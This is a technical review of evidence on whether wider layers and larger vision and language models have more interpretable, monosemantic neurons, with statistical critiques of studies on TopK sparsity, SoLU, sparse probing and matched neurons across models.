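By 2023, image models had grown far larger than AlexNet. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tests whether they had also become easier to interpret, and gives the width argument as one reason to expect that they had. Participants did the two-choice task, predicting which of two images activates a unit more strongly, for 767 randomly chosen units from nine classifiers. The classifiers ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

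The scores were around 80 percent for all nine models, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't raise the scores either.

Most of these comparisons reveal little about width, because the models also differ in depth and in the kinds of layers they use. The exception is the comparison between ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, which have the same depth and basic design. Both consist of blocks that reduce the number of channels, apply 3 × 3 filters, and then expand the channels again. The usual version of Wide ResNet-50 doubles the number of channels inside each block but keeps the same number of output channels. In the last blocks, for example, the inner layers go from 512 to 1,024 channels, while the output stays at 2,048.

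The study found no practically relevant difference between any of its models, including these two. In a later ranking by the automated Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), the wide version seems to come just below the ordinary one.

This is the best-matched pair in the study, but it could easily miss a modest benefit. The researchers planned the experiment to detect differences of ten percentage points. In their pilot, the standard deviation between units was about 15 points. With 84 units per model, that gives a 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two models of

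1.96 × 15 × √(2/84) ≈ 4.5 points

An improvement of three or four points would therefore probably not have been significant. The experiment also sampled units from the block outputs and other layers that are no wider in Wide ResNet-50, which would dilute any effect. The control experiment by Colin and colleagues also showed that participants can sometimes succeed by elimination, which adds a different amount to each model's score.

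The task also tests only the extremes of a unit's activation range. In the main experiment, participants chose between two images from the very top and bottom of that range. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile of activation, performance dropped sharply. They ran this harder test on the ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP, but not on Wide ResNet-50. If widening makes units easier to interpret at moderate activations, where a secondary meaning is more likely to appear, the experiment would not have detected it.

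### Wide layers in 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues obtained a result in 2024 that seems to favour width. Across the 835 image models that they had scored with the MIS, they compared layers by their relative width, which is their width in relation to the rest of their own network. Wider layers had higher average scores. The researchers sorted the layers into five bins by relative width and calculated the correlation between the bins' widths and their average scores:

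| Type of layer | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Batch normalization | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while the Spearman correlation depends only on their order. Zimmermann and colleagues could not explain why the relationship was weaker in batch normalization layers, which rescale the activations of the layer before them.

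The reported correlation of 0.94 is between width and bin averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual layers. If relative width explained just 1 percent of the variation in layers' scores (a correlation of 0.1), sorting 10,000 layers into five equal bins by width and averaging their scores would still typically produce a correlation above 0.97. Width could therefore be almost useless for predicting a single layer's score, despite the reported figure. The effect is also small in absolute terms, since the bin averages all lie within about 0.04 of 0.85.

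With only five points, the relationship's shape is uncertain too. A Spearman correlation of 0.70 means that the averages did not rise steadily from the narrowest bin to the widest. Of the 120 possible orders of five bins, 14 give a correlation at least this high, so a random order would do as well about 12 percent of the time. The following made-up scores produce both of the reported correlations for convolutional and linear layers:

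| Relative width | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.855 | 0.875 |

Here the narrowest layers score higher than those in the next two bins. Removing the bin with the widest layers lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.94 to 0.65.

A more serious problem is that wide layers tend to come late in a network. In ResNet-50, for example, the block outputs grow from 256 channels to 512, 1,024 and finally 2,048. Zimmermann and colleagues found that later layers also score higher, with a correlation of 0.85 between depth and score for convolutional and linear layers, this time over 30 bins. If late layers are easier to interpret for some other reason, such as because they detect whole objects, wide layers will score higher even if width has no effect.

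Scores start high in the earliest layers, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily, and fall again in the last tenth. In a network whose layers widen with depth, this pattern alone could make scores rise unevenly with width, as the made-up scores do.

Layer type may also matter. The top row of the correlation table combines convolutional and linear layers, and linear layers scored slightly higher overall. If the wider bins contain a larger share of linear layers, that alone will raise their averages.

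Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that depth could be a confounder and called their result a hint that widening layers, rather than adding more of them, could make a model more interpretable. Comparing layers at nearly the same depth could help test this. Inside each ResNet-50 block, the inner layers have a quarter as many channels as the output, so the existing scores allow such comparisons, although the layers also differ in filter size.

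Zimmermann and colleagues also got more units from the same information by training sparse autoencoders on one layer of a ResNet-50, with ten times as many units as the layer itself. The layer's channels had an average MIS of 0.854, while the autoencoders' units averaged between 0.892 and 0.922, depending on how strongly training enforced sparsity. This suggests that some of the layer's low score came from how its channels combined information. But the experiment changed both the number of units and their sparsity, so it can't separate their effects. Autoencoders also gave little benefit on a GoogLeNet layer whose channels already averaged 0.912.

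### More accurate models and lower scores

Comparisons between whole networks show the opposite trend. Across the 835 models, Zimmermann and colleagues found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled photographs, had lower average interpretability. Their plot gives a Pearson correlation of −0.54 and a Spearman correlation of −0.59, although their text gives −0.5 and −0.55. A Pearson correlation of −0.54 means that accuracy accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in the models' average scores.

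This does not test the effect of width, because the models differ in architecture, depth, size and training data, and better training can make a model more accurate without adding neurons. But the correlation counts against the hope that the changes that improve image models also make their units easier to interpret.

Zhou and colleagues had found the opposite relationship in 2017. In their study, networks that did better on new classification tasks had more object detectors. Both results can be right, because Zhou and colleagues counted distinct concepts, which a large layer can accumulate even if many of its channels are unreadable, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged interpretability over units. The earlier comparison also included networks trained without labels, which had fewer object detectors and did worse on the new tasks than networks trained with labels. That difference could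 produce much of the correlation.

### Vision transformers of two sizes

In the most recent comparison, from 2026, Colin and colleagues tested six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, differ in size and were trained to classify labelled images. The other four show how much factors other than size matter. They are foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

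The table gives three scores for each model. Localizability is the score for the clicking task, where chance is 50. The other two scores come from the description task. Plausibility measures how well the descriptions matched the images that activated the feature most, with chance at 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Vector length | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
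|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 768 | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | 384 | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 768 | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 768 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 768 | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 768 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

ViT-B did better than ViT-S on localizability and agreement, and the two nearly tied on plausibility. This is mildly encouraging for larger models, but it isn't evidence that individual neurons become easier to interpret, because the features came from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's final representation, which in these transformers is a vector with no neurons of its own. ViT-B's vector and MLP layers are both twice as wide as ViT-S's, so the ratio of MLP width to vector length is the same in both models.

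The autoencoders also differed. Each had ten features for every dimension of the model's vector, or 3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for ViT-B. Both allowed 38 features to be active at each position in the image, so ViT-B's features were active half as often on average. ViT-B's higher scores could come from the model, the larger autoencoder, or this greater sparsity.

Colin and colleagues also chose features differently from the earlier studies. For each of 559 images, they selected the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction. Their scores therefore describe the features that matter most for classifying images, not the average feature. This is more useful for understanding the model's decisions, but a larger model could score well even if a smaller share of all its features were readable.

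How a model was trained seems to matter more here than a doubling of its size. Five of the six models have vectors of length 768, yet their localizability scores range from 71 to 86. That 15-point spread is larger than the 5.7-point difference between ViT-S and ViT-B. All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B on every measure, and also lower than the much smaller ViT-S.

Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of the scores was how concentrated a feature's activations were within an image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability across the six models. People understand a feature that is active on a wheel more clearly than one that is active across half of a street scene. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher on localizability than DINOv2. With only six models, though, it is hard to separate the effect of concentration from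 the effects of other differences between them.

The small number of models also weakens Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance. For classification, the correlations with the three scores were between −0.48 and −0.60, close to what Zimmermann and colleagues found in 835 models. Correlations of this size aren't statistically significant with six models, but that doesn't show there is no relationship.

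### Wider layers and larger models

The finding that wider layers score higher is compatible with the finding that larger models do not, because the first comes from comparing layers within the same network. Doubling the width of every layer in a network leaves their relative widths unchanged. Two made-up networks illustrate this.

| Network | Layer | Channels | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Early | 100 | 0.84 |
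| Small | Late | 200 | 0.88 |
| Large | Early | 400 | 0.81 |
| Large | Late | 800 | 0.85 |

In each network, the wider layer scores 0.04 higher. But the large network scores lower than the small one at both depths, even though each of its layers has four times as many channels. Neither comparison shows how widening a layer would affect its score if nothing else changed.

Larger models may also represent more features. The premise that the number of features grows more slowly than width is more plausible for AlexNet, where tripling the width of conv5 barely changed accuracy, than for a large model that has learned many finer distinctions. None of these studies counted features, so additional features could help explain why more accurate models scored lower, as could differences in training and architecture.

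A model can also have a lower average MIS than another but more readable neurons. Suppose readable units have an average MIS of 0.92 and unreadable ones 0.52. A model with 10,000 units and an average of 0.90 then has 9,500 readable units, while a model with 40,000 units and an average of 0.82 has 30,000.

The image studies give some reason to expect a wider layer to have a larger number of readable neurons, but little reason to expect a larger share of its neurons to be readable. The AlexNet experiment supports the first expectation up to a point, with the caveat about its new classifier. The ResNet pair shows no sign of a higher average, but a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Gilboa and Gur-Ari retrained the same image networks at different widths and thought that single neurons looked less interpretable in the wide ones, but they judged this by eye. A better test would train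 one architecture at several widths, with the same data and classifier, and have people rate a random sample of neurons from each version.

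## Evidence from language models

Korznikov and colleagues ran almost this test on small language models, but with GPT-4o-mini instead of people doing the rating. They trained five-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Every model had an input vector of 256 numbers and was trained on about 4.9 billion tokens, in the same order, over 300,000 steps. The dense models, which had ordinary ReLU neurons, were designed to differ only in their width multiplier.

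The table gives the detection scores of three dense models. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Width multiplier | Neurons per layer | Detection score | 95% interval | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.105 |
| 32 | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.167 |

Making the layers 32 times wider more than doubled the gain over chance. The improvement is modest in absolute terms, with GPT-4o-mini classifying about two more texts out of 20 correctly. A model of the greatest width in which only eight neurons per layer could be active at once scored 0.866, so width alone left most neurons hard to describe.

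The difference in score between the narrowest and widest models is 0.10, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.18 if we treat the two samples of neurons as independent. The steps from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 32 are individually too small to distinguish from zero. So there is fairly good evidence that scores rose, but hardly any about whether they rose steadily or were levelling off.

These intervals account only for the random selection of 100 neurons from each model. Korznikov and colleagues trained each model once, all with the same random seed, so the intervals don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. Every 1,000 steps, they also gave new random weights to any neuron that had almost stopped activating, which developers don't normally do. The wider models had more weights and predicted text better. All the models had five layers, so the results don't show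 whether adding neurons to a layer helps more than adding the same number of weights through extra layers.

The setting probably favours width. Children's stories cover few subjects, and the models' neurons mostly respond to simple things such as sentence patterns and characters' moods. With a fixed input vector and so little to learn, the number of features may well have grown more slowly than the number of neurons, as the width argument requires. A model trained on the whole web has many more rare things to represent.

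The number of unreadable neurons can also grow while the average score rises. Suppose every neuron is either perfectly readable, with a score of 1, or completely unreadable, with a score of 0.5. The three averages would then mean that 13, 21 and 33 percent of neurons are readable. The narrowest layers would have about 33 readable neurons and 223 unreadable ones, and the widest would have about 2,700 readable and 5,500 unreadable. Real scores are more graded, but understanding every neuron would take far more work in the wide model.

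### Larger models

Most other evidence comes from comparing models of different overall size. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain neurons in models smaller and larger than GPT-2 XL. The explanations scored worse as the models got larger, and Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores as plummeting.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of width, because larger models usually also have more layers, and neurons in later layers scored lower. OpenAI suggested that this might be why the method worked poorly on larger models. For example, suppose a neuron's score depends only on its layer, starting at 0.30 in the first layer and dropping by 0.005 with each layer after that. A 12-layer model would average 0.27 and a 48-layer model 0.18, whatever their widths.

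Neurons in larger models could also score lower without mixing more features, if they respond to things too subtle for GPT-4 to describe in a short phrase. OpenAI noted that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for, and found that more capable explainers got higher scores. The trend therefore shows that larger models were harder for the 2023 method to explain, and a better explainer might weaken the trend.

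Human raters found no such decline in a similar comparison. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested a new activation function meant to make neurons more readable against ordinary transformers with 1 to 64 layers, the largest of which had about 50 billion parameters. The raters, who were some of the researchers, looked at around 20 passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing whether the neuron came from an ordinary model or a modified one. They had a minute or two to find a single rule that covered at least 80 percent of the strongest activations.

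The raters found a rule for about 35 percent of neurons in the ordinary models with up to 40 layers and for 33 percent in the 64-layer model. With only 60 neurons per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a moderate rise or fall could have gone unnoticed. But if the share stays near a third, the number of readable neurons grows in proportion to the total number of neurons.

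The raters also had an easier task than GPT-4. They saw only passages that strongly activated the neuron and didn't have to predict its activation on other text. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to several when weakly active. If weaker activations become more mixed as models grow, the raters would have missed the change.

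The same experiments suggest that results from five-layer models may not hold in large ones. The new activation function raised the share of readable neurons by about 25 percentage points in models with up to 40 layers, but by only 9 points in the 64-layer model. Elhage and colleagues did not know why. One of their guesses was that the largest model's neurons represented more sophisticated concepts, which people couldn't recognize in two minutes.

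### Neurons that recur in different models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that behave alike in models from different developers, a method that doesn't require explanations of the neurons. They reasoned that a neuron dominated by one important feature is likely to have a counterpart in another model, while each network mixes its remaining features in its own way.

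To find these counterparts, they ran pairs of models of similar size on about 10 million tokens of the same text and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each has its highest correlation with the other. Dravid and colleagues call such neurons Rosetta Neurons. The models came from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5) and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

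The number of matched neurons R rose with the total number of neurons x according to a power law:

R = c x^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the pair of families. An exponent of 1 would mean that the matched share stays constant, and anything lower means that it shrinks. The largest models had about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest, 2 million compared with 40,000. By the formula, they would have 7 to 15 times as many matched neurons, but the matched share would be only 14 to 31 percent as large. Image models with up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend, so the growth doesn't simply come from having more neurons to compare.

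The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, as expected if they were becoming more monosemantic. Unmatched neurons remained less selective. If matching is a good guide to readability, a larger model has more readable neurons, and they are easier to read, but they are among a much larger number of polysemantic neurons.

Matching is an imperfect guide to interpretability, however. If one model has three neurons for French and its partner has one, at most one of the three can match, even if all three are readable. Larger models may have more such duplicates or divide features in more idiosyncratic ways, and either would lower the matched share. The mutual-match rule also doesn't require a minimum correlation, so two mixed neurons can match if neither has a closer counterpart.

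Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features always outnumber neurons and a feature's importance falls as a power of its rank. Each of the most important features dominates one neuron, and new features appear faster than old ones get neurons of their own. This resembles the case in which importance falls as 1/i, where features still shared dimensions however many the layer had. But the model assumes that features outnumber neurons at every size, so its fit to the curve is weak evidence that they do.

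The falling share need not contradict the rising detection scores on TinyStories. Korznikov and colleagues added neurons while keeping the input vector at 256 numbers and the stories simple. Model families usually lengthen the vector as they add neurons. In Pythia, for example, the MLP layers are four times as wide as the vector at every model size, so a larger model can bring more features into each layer along with more neurons to represent them.

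### How many neurons carry a feature

Researchers can choose a feature and test how many neurons a classifier needs to detect it, instead of choosing a neuron and testing what it responds to. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* for more than 100 features, including programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

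Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to predict whether a feature is present from the activations of at most k neurons in a layer. They lowered k from 256 to 1 and recorded the F1 score on new text at each step. If one neuron does as well as 256, the feature has something close to a dedicated neuron. If the score falls sharply as k shrinks, the model probably spreads the feature over many neurons.

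On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but this varied by feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people were concentrated in fewer neurons in larger models, while those for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest features, such as capitalization, the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models learn rarer features, so some dedicated neurons appear only above a certain size. Larger models can also split one broad feature among several specific neurons. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and online shouting.

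Splitting can lower a layer's score on this test even when its neurons have become more specific. Suppose three neurons each detect a different third of all capitalized text and never activate on anything else. The best single neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓, which gives an F1 score of 0.5. A small model with one neuron that detects all capitalized text would score 1.

The averages may also be biased in the other direction. Gurnee and colleagues used each model's best score from any layer, and larger models have more layers, which gives them more chances to produce a high score.

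A neuron can detect a feature very well and still be polysemantic. In the early layers of language models, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that could almost perfectly distinguish a compound word such as "prime factors" from phrases containing only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. In one model, three such neurons responded to "social security". Each also responded to many other things, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked.

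Neurons in the middle layers looked more specialized. Some were active almost only on French text, on code in the language Go, or on patent documents. Gurnee and colleagues considered these neurons apparently monosemantic but stressed that a rare second meaning is hard to rule out. So a larger model may have better detectors for some chosen features, but sparse probing doesn't measure what share of its neurons is interpretable, because it selects the best neurons and ignores the rest.

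*Learning Towards Emergence* reached a less favourable result with randomly chosen neurons from the same model family. It examined 1,000 neurons from each of six Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each neuron, it identified the feature that produced the most unusual activations and compared those activations with the neuron's activations on all inputs. The larger the model, the less the two differed.

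Both results can be right, since the best neuron for French can improve while the typical neuron responds to a wider mix of features. But *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) used a fixed set of features, as sparse probing does. A neuron that responds only to French legal vocabulary would match a general "French" label less well than a neuron that responds to all French text, so some of the decline could come from general neurons splitting into more specific ones.

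### Whether monosemantic neurons help a model

If mixing features in neurons made models perform better, training might favour it even in layers with enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that larger models do better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disagreed and argued that developers should encourage such neurons. The two groups measured different things, and neither varied layer width.

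Gurnee and colleagues found that switching off one of the French neurons raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest Pythia model, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest. Wang and colleagues began by repeating the test on three Pythia models. They saw the same pattern and took it as a hint that monosemantic neurons matter less as models grow.

A simpler explanation is that the larger model has more neurons. The largest model has about 524,000 and the smallest about 12,000, a ratio of 44, and the effect of removing one neuron fell by a factor of 40. If a fixed share of each model's neurons processed French and contributed equally, removing one would have roughly this much less effect in the larger model, even if every one of them were monosemantic.

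To reduce monosemanticity during training, Wang and colleagues needed a quick way to measure it. Their Monosemantic Scale compares a neuron's current activation z with its average z̄ and its variance S² on earlier inputs:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

This measure is high when a neuron is usually quiet and occasionally very active, but it doesn't measure whether the inputs that activate the neuron have anything in common. If a neuron outputs 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, the measure equals (1 − p)/p. A neuron that responds only to French scores 9 if a tenth of the text is French, while a neuron that responds to both cats and legal contracts scores 99 if each appears in half a percent of the text.

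In each training batch, Wang and colleagues found the activation with the highest φ and replaced it with the neuron's average. They tried three versions, which differ in how the weights behind that neuron then change. The table gives the average change in φ after a training step, the accuracy of the image classifier Swin-B, and the average score of the early language model BERT on a set of language tasks.

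| Treatment of the selected activation | Change in φ (Swin-B) | Swin-B accuracy | BERT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | −0.003% | 85.1% | 79.6 |
| Replaced, no update | +0.017% | 84.6% | 79.6 |
| Replaced, ordinary update | +0.044% | 85.1% | 79.8 |
| Replaced, reversed update | −0.013% | 85.1% | 80.2 |

The reversed update is the method they recommend, and it helped BERT most. With further tuning, BERT's score rose to 80.5, and two smaller Swin models also improved by about 0.2 points. Lowering φ may not explain these gains, because both treatments that raised φ improved the smaller Swin models nearly as much as the reversed update did. On Swin-B, one of these treatments lowered accuracy by half a point and the other left it unchanged, as the reversed update did. Some of the benefit may come from temporarily removing an activation, which forces the network to rely on other neurons.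 Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, can help for the same reason.

Yan and colleagues first checked whether monosemanticity falls with model size. They used a measure that Gurnee and colleagues had derived from an idealized case of superposition: the size of a neuron's input weights multiplied by its bias. In that idealized case, the product becomes more negative as the neurons have to share more features. By this measure, Pythia's 410-million-parameter model was more monosemantic than its 6.9-billion-parameter model, but its 1-billion model was less monosemantic than its 1.4-billion model. The two largest GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than the medium one. Yan and colleagues concluded that monosemanticity has no clear relationship with model size.

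The measure is doubtful because a negative bias doesn't always indicate mixing. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, starting training with negative biases led to more monosemantic neurons. The inconsistent results therefore weaken the case for a decline with size more than they show that size makes no difference.

Yan and colleagues base their positive case on changes within a single model. They applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, and found that the weight-and-bias measure improved in the early layers of three GPT-2 models. Llama models have no biases, so for those they measured how much activations differ between inputs (one minus their cosine similarity), which also rose after DPO. They then added a term to the training objective that pushed activations further apart. On a toxicity test judged by GPT-3.5, this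 raised the share of acceptable answers from 44 to 56 percent for Llama 2 7B, but only from 56 to 57 percent for Llama 3 8B.

Yan and colleagues use "capacity" to mean how well a model learns people's preferences, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on classification and forecasting tasks. Making activations more distinct also doesn't necessarily make neurons monosemantic. In the rotated four-neuron layer, the patterns for French, dog, past tense and date are perpendicular, so they get the best possible score for being distinct, but every neuron responds to all four features.

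## Combining width with enforced sparsity

Widening a layer gives features room for their own neurons, but training can still spread each feature over many neurons. Limiting how many neurons can be active at once discourages this. In the rotated four-neuron layer, each of the four features activates every neuron at ½ or −½. If the layer had to set all but one activation to zero, any of the four could end up as (½, 0, 0, 0), and later layers couldn't distinguish the French feature from the dog feature. In the aligned layer, each feature needs only one neuron, so the limit does no harm unless two features are present together.

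Limiting how many neurons are active on each token doesn't stop a neuron from responding to French in one sentence and dates in another. Preventing that also requires width. If 8 of a layer's 256 neurons are active on each token, the average neuron is active on one token in 32, which is more often than most specific features occur. With 8,192 neurons and the same limit, the average falls to one token in 1,024.

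Researchers have tried enforcing two kinds of sparsity. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one input, and weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has few incoming and outgoing connections.

### Keeping only the largest activations

Korznikov and colleagues enforced activation sparsity with a function called TopK, which keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

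MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

With K = 2, for example, activations of (0.9, 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) become (0.9, 0, 0, 0.7, 0). The layer's output is then 0.9 times the first neuron's value vector plus 0.7 times the fourth's.

They trained a model for every combination of seven width multipliers, from 1 to 64, and five settings of K: 8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit. Their main model has a multiplier of 32 and K = 8. They passed over the 64-fold version because too many of its neurons were dead.

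The main model is the sparse one from the earlier comparison, whose neurons scored 0.866, against 0.667 for the dense model of equal width. The gap of 0.20 (95 percent interval roughly 0.13 to 0.27) is about twice the dense models' improvement from a 32-fold increase in width.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to sparsity, which is reasonable for two models of equal width. But they report no detection scores for narrow sparse models, so we don't know how much enforcing sparsity would help without the extra width. They released all 35 models, so other researchers could test this.

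They also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons from the main model and found a recognizable theme for each, such as planning verbs or loud noises. Some themes hold even when the neuron is only weakly active. One neuron responds most strongly to "lesson" in phrases like "learned a hard lesson", and at about a tenth of that strength it responds to "learned that". Another, less consistent neuron responds most strongly to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "she saw something strange:", but its weak activations include a passage about a character who regrets throwing away a telephone. TopK removes a neuron's weak responses only when enough other neurons are more active, so some neurons may still respond weakly to unrelated text.

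### What the limit costs

Limiting the number of active neurons makes a model worse at predicting text, and widening it makes up for this. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss L to their 35 models, where M is the width multiplier:

L = c · M^α · K^β

The fitted values are c = 1.696, α = −0.038 and β = −0.015. Since both exponents are negative, the loss falls as either M or K rises. If K drops from 64 to 8, the multiplier has to rise from M₁ to some M₂ to keep the loss the same:

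M₁^α · 64^β = M₂^α · 8^β

(M₂ / M₁)^α = 8^β

M₂ / M₁ = 8^(β/α) = 8^0.39 ≈ 2.3

Cutting the number of active neurons eightfold therefore requires about 2.3 times the width. If α and β are set at opposite ends of their 95 percent intervals, the factor ranges from 1.9 to 3.0.

Even this range may be too narrow, because the effect of K is small compared with the errors in the fit. According to the formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 at a fixed width raises the loss by only 3.2 percent. For the main model, the measured loss was 1.466, which is 1.7 percent higher than the predicted 1.441.

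The figure of 2.3 also applies only to models that are already sparse. The main model needed a multiplier of 32 to match the loss of a dense model with a multiplier of 4. This eightfold increase in width raises the number of MLP weights from 2.6 million to 21 million.

Computation rises less than the number of weights, because the layer can skip the value vectors of inactive neurons. But it still has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest. This takes about 2.1 million multiplications per layer for each token, four times as many as the matching dense layer needs. Korznikov and colleagues cite mixture-of-experts models as evidence that very wide layers can be practical. These models save computation by dividing their MLP neurons into groups and using only a few groups for each token, whereas TopK compares every neuron in the layer. Korznikov and colleagues also note that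 the neurons in such models remain polysemantic.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

If mixed neurons arise because a narrow layer approximates a wider, sparser one, then compressing a sparse layer should produce them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons (the student) to match the outputs of their main model's sparse middle layer, which has 8,192 neurons (the teacher), given the same inputs. The student's normalized squared error was 0.078, where 0 is a perfect copy.

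To see where each teacher neuron ended up, they averaged every student neuron's activation over the inputs on which that teacher neuron was active, then scaled the averages to add up to 1:

a(s | t) ∝ average activation of student neuron s when teacher neuron t is active

About 20 student neurons accounted for 80 percent of a typical teacher neuron's total. A typical student neuron drew 80 percent of its total from about 150 teacher neurons. The four teacher neurons that most influenced one student neuron respond to the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and each promotes a different kind of continuation.

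The student's weights also reflected these mixtures. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the teacher neurons mixed into it, giving more influence to those with a larger share. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the neurons.

The figures of 20 and 150 are not independent. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons maps to 20 student neurons, there are 163,840 links, or 160 for each of the 1,024 student neurons. The eightfold difference would appear even if the student had spread everything evenly, in which case the figures would be about 819 and 6,554. Both figures are far below those numbers, which is more informative because it shows that each feature occupies a small part of the student layer.

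The method may also overstate the mixing. Several teacher neurons are usually active together, so the average for one of them includes the student's responses to the others. Two teacher neurons that are active on the same inputs will therefore have similar averages even if the student represents them separately. This could explain the finding that teacher neurons that often occur together have more similar patterns in the student. The finding would be surprising if accurate, because features that rarely occur together can share neurons with less interference.

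The student was narrower than the teacher and also had no limit on active neurons, so either change could have caused the mixing. The main comparison missing for the question of width is a dense student with all 8,192 neurons, which would show whether removing the limit is enough to cause mixing. The dense model of that width had a low detection score, which suggests that much of the mixing would still occur.

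### Softer limits

Earlier attempts to make neurons less active did not force any of them to zero. The activation function that Elhage and colleagues tested in *Softmax Linear Units* makes neurons compete instead:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax gives each neuron in the layer a positive share. The shares add up to 1, and the largest inputs get most of the total. Multiplying each input by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) at about (4, 0, 0, 0) but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that relies on one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size.

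In early experiments, this function seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. The modified models that the raters judged had both changes.

LayerNorm may have restored performance by partly undoing the competition between neurons. If the softmax shrinks every part of a spread-out feature by the same factor, LayerNorm can enlarge the feature again for later layers to use. The raters saw activations from before this step, when such features still looked negligible. Elhage and colleagues concluded that their activation function probably makes some features easier to read while hiding others. TopK doesn't have this problem because rescaling can't recover an activation that the layer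 has set to zero.

A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function fell about halfway between the ordinary and modified models in its share of readable neurons. Competition between neurons may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

Bills and colleagues also found that changing the activation function, including to sparser ones, could raise the scores of GPT-4's explanations.

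A later method limits activity only during training. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper et al., 2025) adds weights that learn to select the k most relevant MLP neurons and attention units for each input. During training, the model processes each text twice, once normally and once with only the selected units active, and learns from the sum of the two losses. After training, the selection mechanism is removed, leaving an ordinary transformer.

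Ferrao and colleagues trained small models on TinyStories and scored every neuron in two of them with the explain-and-simulate method. The average score was 0.46 for a self-ablating model trained with k = 2 and 0.41 for an ordinary model. The circuit for identifying the indirect object of a sentence had 30 connections in the self-ablating model and 79 in the ordinary one. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 6.66 for the self-ablating model and 5.73 for the ordinary one.

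| Model | Circuit connections | Perplexity | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
| k = 8 | 70 | 6.97 | 0.74 |
| k = 4 | 41 | 6.73 | 0.72 |
| k = 2 | 30 | 6.66 | 0.73 |
| k = 1 | 38 | 6.49 | 0.62 |

These models select units across the whole network at once. In a second version that selects them separately in each layer, the circuits had between 30 and 54 connections, with no clear trend as k fell.

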